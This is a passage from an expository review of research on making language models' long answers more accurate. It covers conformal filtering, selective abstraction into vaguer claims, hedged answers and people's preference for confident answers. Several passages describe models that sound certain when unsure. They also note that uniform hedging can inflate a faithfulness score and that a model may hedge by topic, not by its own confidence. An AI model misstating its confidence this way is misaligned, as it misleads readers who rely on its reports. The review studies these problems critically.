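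For Qwen3-8B, this raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. Further training with guidance from a larger model raised recall to 76.8% and lowered precision slightly, to 69.7%. On biographies alone, the first stage raised precision from 31% to 46%, still far below the level a user would request.

A version with an adjustable accuracy level seems possible. When the researchers changed some "unreliable" labels to "reliable" while the model was answering, the answers grew longer, and the opposite change shortened them. A control that shifted the labels could therefore make answers stricter or fuller, but someone would still have to measure the accuracy at each setting.

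### Choosing between the methods, and choosing a level

Conformal filtering is the only one of these methods with a guarantee, and it can always meet its target because it can return nothing. If a trained model has learned almost nothing about a person, no setting will make its biography of them 90% accurate unless it has also learned to abstain.

The trained models take less computation to run because they write the answer once. The best version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter needs five extra answers to every question, plus a model to split the answer into claims and another to rejoin them. Rejoining can also break the guarantee, which assumes that the final text neither adds nor removes a claim. When Luo and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite answers for their training data, a check found that about 4% of the rewritten answers weren't fully supported by the original reasoning and answer.

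Both approaches choose among claims the model has already written. Mohri and Hashimoto's theory would also allow replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one, but their implementation only deletes claims.

None of these studies asked people to choose a level, and there are good reasons to doubt that most people could do it well. One is that "90% accurate" has at least two meanings. Gong and colleagues' definition would allow three false claims in a thirty-claim biography of Korvin, while the conformal definition requires nine out of ten biographies to contain no false claims at all. If errors were independent, meeting the conformal definition would require each claim in a thirty-claim biography to be about 99.6% likely to be true. Someone who asks a conformal filter for 90% with the first meaning in mind will lose far more of the answer than they expected.

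People also can't know in advance how many claims a given accuracy target will remove. At the same 90% target, GPT-4o-mini kept 60% of its claims on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions. A hospital or a law firm could measure this on its own questions and set the target for its staff, but an individual user has no calibration set.

The most practical arrangement may be to show readers which claims are removed at each level. A higher cut-off only removes claims, so an interface could let a reader raise the level and watch Korvin's birth date disappear. However, the guarantee assumes that someone fixed the level before seeing the answer, so it no longer holds for a reader who lowers the level until the birth date comes back. Cherian and colleagues' adaptive levels stay valid because they are set by a rule that the calibration takes into account.

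## Saying something vaguer instead of nothing: selective abstraction

When a filter deletes Edda Korvin's birth date, it also removes the year and the decade, even if the model had high confidence in both. Most facts can be stated correctly at several levels of detail, so a model with low confidence in the exact version can give a less precise one instead of guessing or leaving the fact out.

### How standard grading treats a coarser answer

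In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when a professor named Mark Bils was born. It answered March 22, May 19 and August 15, always in 1958. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right. A test whose only reference answer is "December 1, 1958" would also reject "1958", so the model would not score higher by giving only the year.

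The GRANOLA-EQ test has 12,452 questions, each with a list of accepted answers ordered from specific to general. For the author of *The Adding Machine*, it accepts "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". An answer counts as accurate if it matches any of these, and a separate informativeness score gives less credit the more general the match is.

Accepting coarser answers raised the accuracy of ordinary replies by only about 5 points, because the models rarely gave such answers. The gain was close to 20 points with a method called DRAG, which samples several replies and has a model state the most specific thing they have in common (for Bils, that would be "1958").

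With PaLM 2-M, an older Google model, DRAG and a prompt that allowed "I don't know" both cut wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. With the prompt, the model abstained on 20% of questions and gave a correct but coarser answer to 5%. With DRAG, it abstained on 7% and gave a correct but coarser answer to 20%. By subtraction, both methods gave the exact answer to slightly under 40% of questions, down from about 45%. DRAG therefore often gave readers a coarse fact where the prompt gave them nothing, while producing almost as many exact answers.

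DRAG's accuracy also held up for obscure subjects when coarse answers counted as correct. Yona and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models know something about these subjects, but in less detail. They acknowledge that part of this may be guesswork. A model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name, but it is unlikely to guess the city.

Newer benchmarks still give such answers little credit. Haas and colleagues' grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified treat "around 100k" as not attempted when the reference is about 120,000. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) classes "25" as partially correct when the answer is 24.8, but its main index gives partially correct answers the same zero as abstentions. A vague answer therefore scores better than an error but no better than "I don't know".

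### The Earhart ladder

In February 2026, Goren and colleagues extended the idea to long answers with a method called Selective Abstraction. It resembles their earlier method for labeling images, *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024), which lets an unsure model retreat from "golden retriever" to "dog". For text, one model carries out every step:

1. It writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into claims, each with one entity and one fact.
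3. It rates its confidence in every claim from 0 to 100.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of vaguer versions, each of which must follow from the one before.
5. It rates every version on the ladder, taking the original claim's rating as a starting point.
6. A program keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies.
7. The model joins the selected claims into a new text.

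Their example is the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", which contains claims about her nationality, profession and birth date. Suppose the model doubts only the date. The confidences below and the counts of people used for the last column are invented.

| Version | Confidence | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Born on July 24, 1897 | 55% | 0.70 |
| Born in July 1897 | 70% | 0.49 |
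| Born in 1897 | 88% | 0.34 |
| Born in the 1890s | 96% | 0.20 |
| Born in the 19th century | 99% | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 85%, the new text would say that Earhart was born in 1897, and at 95% it would say she was born in the 1890s. A filter that only deletes would remove her birth in both cases. The exact date is right, so abstraction also loses true content here, but less than deletion does.

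### Measuring what a vaguer claim keeps

To compare the two approaches, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of how much a claim tells the reader. In theirs, a claim carries more information the fewer entities it fits:

- information = 1 − log(entities the claim fits) ÷ log(all entities of that type)

Scores range from 0 for a claim that fits everyone to 1 for a claim that fits a single person. The counts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which listed 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" therefore scores about 0.39 and "born in England" about 0.28. "Born in England" fits nearly seven times as many people but keeps about 70% of the information, because the formula uses logarithms.

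The Earhart column assumes the same total, with 50,000 people born in 1897, 500,000 in the decade and 2.5 million in the century. It also assumes that the 1897 births were spread evenly over the year. Giving only the year then keeps about 48% of the information in the full date, and giving only the decade keeps 28%.

Scores based on Wikidata are approximate. On 500 claims, they differed by an average of 0.135 from the scores of an AI system that researched the counts on the web, which is more than the difference between the scores for London and England. Averaging over thousands of claims should reduce the random part of this error, but a single claim's score isn't very reliable.

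### Less detail compared with deletion

As the threshold rises, coverage falls, and the share of unsupported claims, which the paper calls risk, usually falls too. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and a lower AURC means fewer errors for the amount of information kept.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on the 183 FActScore biographies and on 76 LongFact prompts, and had an AI agent check claims against Wikipedia. The table shows AURC multiplied by 100.

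| Model | Biographies, deletion | Biographies, abstraction | Reduction | LongFact, deletion | LongFact, abstraction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 35.61% | 13.99 | 12.50 | 10.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 26.26% | 36.42 | 28.99 | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 16.81% | 32.38 | 27.86 | 13.95% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 46.99 | 40.31 | 14.22% | 15.79 | 14.02 | 11.25% |
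| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.90 | 41.09 | 10.47% | 30.27 | 27.26 | 9.93% |

Each pair of areas spans the same range of coverage, so GPT-5.2's average error rate on biographies was 35.61% lower with abstraction than with deletion. Both methods used the same confidence ratings to decide which claims to edit. Some of the content lost through deletion is therefore due to the method rather than a limit of the model's confidence signal.

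However, an area of 59 means that at least 59% of gpt-oss-20b's claims were unsupported on average, even with abstraction. The checking method may also favor vague claims. If Wikipedia gives only the decade of someone's birth, a correct full date counts as an error and the decade counts as correct, so abstraction appears to fix a mistake even though the original date was right.

The study compared Selective Abstraction with seven alternatives, including deletion. In the closest competitor, the model revised each doubtful claim separately, without writing a ladder. Averaged over the models, Selective Abstraction's AURC was 7% lower than this competitor's on biographies and 8% lower on LongFact, though it was very slightly higher for gpt-oss-120b's biographies. Much of the benefit apparently comes from editing claims one at a time, and the ladder adds a modest improvement.

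The other five work on the whole answer:

- asking the model to revise its answer once
- repeating that revision up to four times
- asking for a level of detail that fits the model's uncertainty
- a long-answer version of DRAG
- Chain-of-Verification, in which the model checks its own draft

At equal coverage, their average error rates were 11 to 20 percentage points higher than Selective Abstraction's on biographies and 4 to 26 points higher on LongFact. Adding a confidence threshold to the prompts for revision and level of detail made no consistent difference.

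One of the better sample texts is gpt-oss-120b's account of the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak. Originally, 26% of its claims were unsupported. At a threshold of 90%, this fell to 14% and the text kept 83% of its information. At 98%, it fell to 6% and the text kept 47% of its information, with a fatality rate of "at least 20%" becoming "double-digit".

### Setting the threshold for a target error rate

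A developer who wants at most 10% of claims to be wrong can choose the threshold from examples, much as in conformal filtering. For each claim in a calibration set, a program finds the lowest threshold at which the selected version is correct. This threshold is 0 if the original claim is correct. If the day and month of Earhart's birth were wrong but the year was right, it would be 70% in the table above, because "born in July 1897" passes any lower threshold.

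The program then ranks these values and picks the threshold by the same rule as conformal filtering. Its target is a share of claims, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's main guarantee applies to whole answers.

Goren and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times for every model and benchmark, using 30% of the prompts for calibration. The average error rate was close to the target, although individual runs varied. Thresholds chosen on LongFact also worked roughly as intended on biographies. The mathematical guarantee assumes that claims are interchangeable draws from one source. But claims about the same obscure person tend to be wrong together, so a thousand claims from twenty biographies are weaker evidence than a thousand unrelated claims.

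### A smaller gain for a more accurate model

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, ran a simpler version on all 2,280 LongFact prompts with the newer GPT-5.4. Each claim had only one vaguer version, so the system could keep the claim, replace it with that version or delete it. A supported claim scored 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its vaguer form. A deletion scored 0, and an unsupported claim scored −1.

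| Policy | Average score per claim |
|---|---|
| Leave the answer alone | 0.846 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 0.902 |
| Keep, make vaguer or delete, with preset thresholds | 0.852 |
| Keep, make vaguer or delete, with calibrated thresholds | 0.913 |
| The same three choices, made perfectly | 0.936 |

Replacing claims with vaguer versions scored only 0.011 higher than deleting them. GPT-5.4's drafts were already 92.3% supported, so deleting exactly the unsupported claims would score 0.923, and a perfect system that used vaguer versions would score only 0.013 more. The published counts imply that only about 28% of the unsupported claims had a supported vaguer version. Adding more levels of vagueness might raise that share, but some claims, such as one about an invented prize, would still be false however vaguely they were worded.

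The choice of threshold mattered more than whether vaguer versions were available. With preset thresholds, the system made so many true claims vaguer that its output scored barely above the unedited draft.

### When the model is wrong about its own confidence

Selective Abstraction relies on the model's own confidence ratings. Goren and colleagues tested these ratings for gpt-oss-120b on biographies and found an AUROC of 0.74, near the bottom of the published range for factual questions. The best confidence score based on word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.69. Abstraction still had a 27% lower AURC than deletion with that score, so its advantage doesn't depend on using the model's own ratings.

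The ratings on a ladder aren't independent evidence, though, because the prompt instructs the model to rate a more general claim higher than the original. That ordering is logically correct, but it doesn't determine how much higher the rating should be. A model may rate "born in the 1890s" at 96% mainly because the instructions call for a large number.

In a sample biography of the film director George Cukor, a false claim stayed in because its rating was too high. About 70% of gpt-oss-20b's draft was unsupported. A threshold of 75% changed his birth date to "the 1890s" but kept the statement that he died on August 11, 1993, a decade after his actual death. The false date disappeared only at a threshold of 98%, when the text had lost 82% of its information.

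Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, avoid self-reported ratings. They treat a vaguer claim as one that allows more possible answers, and complete abstention as allowing all of them. They sample 100 answers from a small model, group those that mean the same thing, and have GPT-4o write a statement that covers the most common answer and its nearest neighbors. They then use labeled questions to set how many of the samples the statement must cover to reach a required accuracy. On SimpleQA, the accuracy of new answers stayed close to the required level. But if all the samples give the same wrong answer, the statement will be specific and wrong.

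### True but useless

At the 98% threshold, Cukor's biography says, "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims to match a requested confidence level. It changed Miguel Díaz's birth date from May 8, 1994 to "1994", and then to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

The information measure scores a vague claim by how many other entities it rules out, whether or not the reader needs to rule them out. If a prescription calls for 5 mg of a drug, "less than 100 mg" is true and excludes many other drugs, but a patient who acted on it could take nearly twenty times the dose. For someone who asks who Amelia Earhart was, "aviator" is the most important word in the answer. Yet if Wikidata listed 30,000 aviators, that claim would score 0.37, about half as much as her exact birth date.

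Goren and colleagues tested usefulness more directly by showing three AI judges 100 pairs of original and abstracted answers without saying which was which. The judges could look up facts. By majority vote, they preferred the abstracted answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority on 25.

The results differed greatly between models. For gpt-oss-120b, the abstracted answer won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none. For GPT-5.2, the most accurate model in the study, it won 3 and lost 12, often because the two answers were about equally correct and the original had more detail. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the result fits the small gain with GPT-5.4 and suggests that abstraction is most useful for models that make many errors. People may not notice those errors without looking anything up, since they tend to like precise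 answers.

### Extra calls, or training the model to choose

Splitting an answer and writing ladders takes a lot of computation. gpt-oss-120b's biographies averaged about 70 claims, and each doubtful claim needs its own ladder and set of ratings. In a test on ten biographies, the average time rose from 109 to 281 seconds, even with the ladders written in parallel. Asking the same model to reason for longer took 231 seconds and lowered the error rate only from 81% to 79%. Abstraction at a threshold of 80% lowered the error rate to 64% and kept 76% of the information.

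A model that chose the right level of detail in its first draft would avoid these extra steps. Ellinger and Groh (2026) tried to train a model to do this in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*. For questions about when and where famous people were born and died, they sampled 20 answers from a model and found the most specific value that at least 16 agreed on. If 16 answers gave the same year but different days, the model learned to give the year. If the answers had too little in common, it learned to say "I don't know".

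They scored a wrong answer at −1, an abstention at 0 and a correct answer between 0 and 1 depending on its detail. As a comparison, a program cut every date from the untrained model to the same level, which they chose afterwards to give the best score. That level was the century for the smallest model and the year for the others. These are the scores for dates:

| Model | Untrained | Every date cut to one level | Trained |
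|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised their accuracy from 38% to 75%, so well over half of its wrong dates contained the right year. Ministral and Qwen scored higher still with training, which let them keep the full date when they could recall it. Gemma, the largest model, would have scored higher if its dates had simply been cut to the year. On other types of questions, training also led Gemma to give many wrong answers where it had previously abstained. Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring only 80% agreement may have encouraged this.

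They also compared the models with a program that gave a generic answer to every question, such as "an author" when asked who wrote a book. They ranked a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error, and used detail only to choose between two correct answers. By that rule, the generic program won more comparisons than it lost against every model, trained or untrained. A score that heavily favors avoiding errors can thus reward a system with no information about the question's subject.

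### What a vague claim implies

A vague claim can be true and still mislead. Someone who reads that Korvin was born "in the early 1920s" may conclude that no record of the exact date survives and not look it up, when in fact the model failed to recall it. The reader also can't tell from the wording whether the model is unsure or is leaving out a detail to save space.

Vagueness can also hide how unreliable the system is. gpt-oss-20b's original biography of Cukor contains errors that a film enthusiast would spot at once, giving them reason to distrust the rest. The abstracted version removes most of those warning signs, though the same model wrote it. Goren and colleagues recommend that developers in high-stakes uses tell readers when a system has made claims vaguer, and add source checks and expert review.

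## Keeping uncertain claims and saying so: hedged answers

A hedge shows readers that the model is unsure, which a vaguer claim would hide. For example, a model can write that Edda Korvin was born on 14 March 1921 and add that it isn't sure of the date, instead of changing the date to "the early 1920s".

Yona and colleagues base their 2026 proposal on hedging. If only confident errors count as hallucinations, a model no longer has to choose between stating an answer as fact and abstaining. If it is 60% sure of each answer in a group and right about 60% of them, it can hedge them all instead of withholding them. The reader then gets the correct answers along with the wrong 40%, all marked as hypotheses to check.

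### Matching the wording to the model's consistency

Yona and colleagues require *faithful uncertainty*, meaning that a model should hedge a claim according to how consistently it would make that claim if asked again. "I am confident" means that the model would probably repeat the answer, and "I am unsure" means that it might well contradict itself.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases the chatbots clearly contradicted themselves. Most users ask only once, so they never see these contradictions.

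Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned the idea into a measure with three parts:

- confidence = the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim
- decisiveness = the probability a reader would give the claim, judging only by its wording
- faithfulness = 1 − the average gap between confidence and decisiveness

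They sampled 20 extra answers per question and had a language model judge both contradictions and decisiveness.

Suppose the model writes 20 more biographies of Korvin. All of them describe her as Hungarian, but only eight are compatible with the birth date in the draft. The model's confidence is then 100% in her nationality and 40% in the date.

| Wording | Decisiveness, nationality | Decisiveness, date | Faithfulness |
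|---|---|---|---|
| Both stated flatly | 100% | 100% | 0.7 |
| Both hedged with "I think" | 70% | 70% | 0.7 |
| Only the date hedged, with "possibly" | 100% | 40% | 1.0 |

Hedging both claims scores no better than hedging neither on faithfulness, which compares how confident each claim sounds with how consistently the model makes it. It also gives the reader no clue which claim to check. Hedging both could still be perfectly calibrated, because calibration is averaged over many claims. If claims like the nationality are always right, claims like the date are right 40% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common, a model that sounds 70% sure of everything is right 70% of the time.

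A model can also be faithful but badly calibrated. If it stated the same wrong date without hedging in all 20 biographies, its faithfulness for that claim would be perfect.

### A score that constant hedging can raise

Average faithfulness is a poor way to compare models. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so it looks faithful if it is seldom unsure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts answers into ten levels of confidence and gives each level equal weight. A model that never hedges scores 0.5, because its faithfulness at each level equals its confidence there, and the levels average 0.5.

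Yona and colleagues interpret a score of 0.5 as meaning that a model's wording is independent of its confidence, and report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. But some uninformative wordings score differently. If a model attached "there is a fifty-fifty chance" to every answer, the gap would range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. The model would score 0.75, above the typical range, though readers would learn nothing about individual answers. A model may therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.6 just by hedging more, without hedging the right claims.

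### How well recent models match their words to their confidence

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often sounded certain when their confidence was low. With the best of several simple prompts for each set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. But for 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23. The prompts evidently made the models hedge more without matching the hedges much better to their confidence.

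Liu and colleagues then wrote prompts that tell a model to reflect on its own confidence. These prompts raised cMFG by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple uncertainty prompt in 83% of comparisons. Methods designed to make confidence match accuracy were less helpful, and two of the three tested cut cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29.

A model might still use hedging phrases consistently, so that "perhaps" always means 80% confidence, even if people use the word differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They calculated the model's average confidence when it used each phrase and checked whether that average predicted its confidence on other questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions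 from the same set and 0.26 on other sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all reflected similar confidence levels, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across question sets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from which hedge it chooses. The phrases differed even less in the four models that Liu and Cohan retested with a prompt like those in *MetaFaith*.

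Reasoning models write out their working, which gives them more room to express doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the steps of that working in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. Training Llama 3.1 8B on long reasoning examples made it sound much less sure on graduate-level questions, with decisiveness falling from 0.80 to 0.46. But its confidence, estimated from internal activity, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. Faithfulness, measured with an adjusted version of cMFG, dropped from 0.82 to 0.53.

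Gani and colleagues also found that different measures of a model's internal confidence disagree. Across whole reasoning traces, the wording correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on word probabilities but at only 0.10 with confidence based on resampling. This complicates the claim that faithful uncertainty is easier to achieve than truthfulness. Yona and colleagues argue that it is easier because a model needs only to report its internal state, which is available inside the system, instead of matching the outside world. But developers would first have to decide which measure of that state the wording should match.

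### Rewarding an answer for what a reader can predict from it

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge hedges by their effect on readers. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its answers let readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions, so that forecasts made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, in four steps:

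1. A language model turns a trivia question with a known answer into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. Llama writes many paragraphs for the request, and another model merges them into one summary. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% name another, the summary states confidence levels to match.
3. Llama trains on these summaries, which teaches it to express such confidence in a single attempt.
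4. In reinforcement learning, Llama writes a new paragraph. A simulated reader uses it to list possible answers to the trivia question and gives each a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer.

Because the reward is logarithmic, it is highest on average when the paragraph conveys the probabilities that the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence narrows Korvin's birthplace to Pécs or Győr, and Pécs is right in 60% of such cases. The average reward is highest, at −0.67, if the paragraph leads the reader to put 60% on Pécs and 40% on Győr. If it leads the reader to put 95% on Pécs, the average falls to −1.23, because the reader is confidently wrong in 40% of cases and the logarithm penalizes each of those heavily.

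Unlike a precision reward, this reward also discourages omission. If the paragraph leaves out the true birthplace, the reader gives that answer a probability near zero, and the logarithm of that probability is a large penalty. The model scores better by including a doubtful fact with suitable odds, if the question is about that fact.

Band and colleagues compared this model with a version of Llama trained on the same trivia data to state correct answers. Both human and simulated readers made forecasts that were much better calibrated, and at least as accurate, when they read the calibrated model's paragraphs. The benefit extended to science questions and biographies, though neither was in the training data.

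A sample biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne shows that the hedges can be uneven. The model gives a 75% chance that he was a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and a 90% chance that he won design awards including the Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism. It lists Ireland and Scotland as possible birthplaces, but he was born in South Africa. Band and colleagues add that their models tend to make less precise claims, which explains part of their gain in accuracy on biographies.

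Later methods change the wording at different stages. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training on answers whose hedges already match the model's consistency, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes rewriting finished answers. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that had been confidently wrong became uncertain when wrong after it was trained to state its confidence. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that, on mathematics and programming problems, models mostly state the same few confidence values whether their answers are right or wrong, even after some kinds of calibration training.

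### Admitting gaps in a long answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to admit uncertainty about particular facts in long answers. They split the model's own answers into claims, checked them and rewrote some of the false ones as statements such as "I am not sure when she was born." They trained the model first on these examples, then on comparisons that ranked answers highest when they admitted uncertainty about false claims and lowest when they did so about true ones.

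The table shows average counts per answer for Mistral 7B, before and after training. The questions in WildHallu are about people and things that came up in real chatbot conversations.

| Questions | True claims | False claims | Admissions of uncertainty after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 |

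The answers lost between 9% and 31% of their true claims after the training, although Yang and colleagues conclude that it preserves the total information content. The tradeoff was good for biographies, where the model lost one true claim for every four errors it avoided, but on LongFact it lost more than two true claims for every error avoided. When the researchers asked the model directly about the LongFact facts it had said it was unsure of, it got only 55% of them wrong, so many of its expressions of doubt were unnecessary.

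The losses come partly from the chosen wording. "I am not sure when she was born" contains no date, so it amounts to abstaining on one fact, though unlike a deletion, it shows the reader where the gap is. "Possibly born on 14 March 1921" would also have given the reader something to check.

### Objections to the proposal

Counting only confident errors as hallucinations can seem to just relabel the other errors. Korvin's hedged biography still contains all six of the draft's false claims, but only one now counts as a hallucination. By this measure, a developer could report a large reduction in hallucinations without correcting any false claims.

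Whether the change is a real improvement depends on how informative the hedges are. If a birth date is accurately marked "40% likely", a casual reader can accept it and a historian can look it up, each using their own confidence threshold, whereas abstention imposes the developer's threshold on both. But this works only if claims that the model repeats 40% of the time are right about 40% of the time, so users need calibration as well as faithfulness. Developers should also keep reporting the total number of false claims, hedged or not.

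A model that is consistently wrong is a harder problem, because wording that faithfully reflects its confidence will present the error as certain. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", still count them as hallucinations and expect that only additional knowledge will fix them. Partly for this reason, they see work on hedging as complementary to work on factual accuracy, while critics fear it will be a distraction. They also note that developers already have strong incentives to add knowledge. To those who would rather search for better truth detectors, they reply that usable confidence signals already exist.

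Hedges also make answers longer. After LoGU training, Mistral's answers on WildHallu grew from 212 to 267 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the number of statements, including admissions of uncertainty, fell from 29 to 27. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that constant hedging can be tiresome and may look like incompetence. They reply that a hedge can be limited to a single date or line of code, and that their proposal doesn't cover creative writing.

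Hedges can protect the developer more than the reader. If only confident errors count, putting "possibly" before every claim lets the developer escape blame. The definition of faithfulness penalizes needless hedges as well as missing ones, but cMFG is a weak safeguard because constant fifty-fifty hedging scores 0.75. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions someone obscure, without drawing on its own confidence. An evaluator could look for this by comparing obscure facts that the model repeats consistently with obscure facts on which its answers vary. If it hedges both equally often, it is responding to the topic rather than to its own confidence.

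## What people reward: studies of confident and detailed answers

Developers have little reason to build models that give vague or hedged answers if readers prefer confident guesses. Psychologists studied this preference long before chatbots existed. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster reported three studies in which people ranked estimates of the same quantity. For one item, which they describe again in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), participants saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and learned that the correct number was 159. About 90% thought the first estimate was better, although only the second contained the correct number.

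The choice makes some sense for someone who needs a single number. The midpoint of the first range, 145, is 14 below the correct number, and the midpoint of the second, 175, is 16 above it, so the first range gives a slightly better estimate even though it excludes the correct number.

Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a tradeoff between informativeness, which falls as a range gets wider, and an error measure that takes the claimed precision into account:

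- normalized error = distance from the midpoint to the truth ÷ width of the range

The normalized error is 1.4 (14/10) for the first estimate and 0.06 (16/250) for the second. Most participants evidently thought the extra informativeness was worth the larger normalized error. But the measure also implies that people will be much less forgiving of a narrow estimate that misses by many times its own width than of one that just misses. For example, "130 to 132" has a normalized error of 14, about ten times that of "120 to 140", though the two midpoints are almost equally far from the truth.

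This result doesn't carry over directly to chatbots. The participants knew the right answer and could see that the narrow estimate was close to it, whereas a chatbot user can see how precise an answer is but not how wrong it is. Many hallucinations, such as an invented prize, also aren't close to the truth.

People also favor precision when they make estimates themselves. In 1997, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. The ranges contained the answer 43% of the time. The median participant would have had to make every range 17 times as wide to reach 95%. At that width, an estimate of "200 to 260 million" for the US population would run from below zero to 740 million.

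Still, listeners can infer something about the accuracy of a human estimate from its precision, because people who gave wider ranges tended to make larger errors. When 44 students chose how precisely to answer, as if replying to a friend, they missed by more than ten times the width of their range in only 1.8% of cases. ChatGPT gave Mark Bils's birthday as March 22 when it is December 1, an error 254 times the one-day precision its answer implied. A listener used to human estimates would expect a much smaller error.

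Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who could choose how much detail to give often gave answers too precise to meet their own standard of confidence, especially when they knew little. When "don't know" was an option, they could avoid choosing between an answer they doubted and one too vague to be informative.

### What raters penalize at first sight

Developers often train models on ratings from people who read an answer once. These ratings record immediate preferences, and the raters may never find out whether the answers were true.

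Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how different faults in a text affect people's ratings of it. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of fault in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less.

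Raters can spot a refusal without checking anything, which probably explains part of the difference. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers scored 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. But the refusal category includes both "I don't know" and refusals on safety grounds, so the result doesn't show how much raters dislike an admission of ignorance.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers looked for errors in 1,500 texts, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

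| Tone | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, where the researchers found the most. The instructions asked the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they may have thought they didn't need to because the texts sounded assertive.

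The researchers' percentages are less certain than they look because they probably represent only about 6, 12 and 14 faulty texts, from a total of 300 spread over five writing styles. That is too few to establish that an authoritative tone makes a model less accurate. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The evidence that raters miss more errors in assertive texts is stronger, though Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they themselves were not entirely unbiased judges.

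Ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68. This could mean that an assertive tone raises quality ratings or that good answers sound assertive. Raters also preferred longer answers, up to the point where the text became repetitive. These habits aren't entirely fixed. When people had to look for errors before giving an overall rating, their ratings reflected those errors more closely.

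In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias against hedging in training materials. They tested an open reward model, a program that learns from human choices to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers use its scores to train chatbots. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, with replies containing only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's". Plain openings, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, scored highest at 4.03 on average, followed by expressions of certainty at 0.82 and hedges at −1.86.

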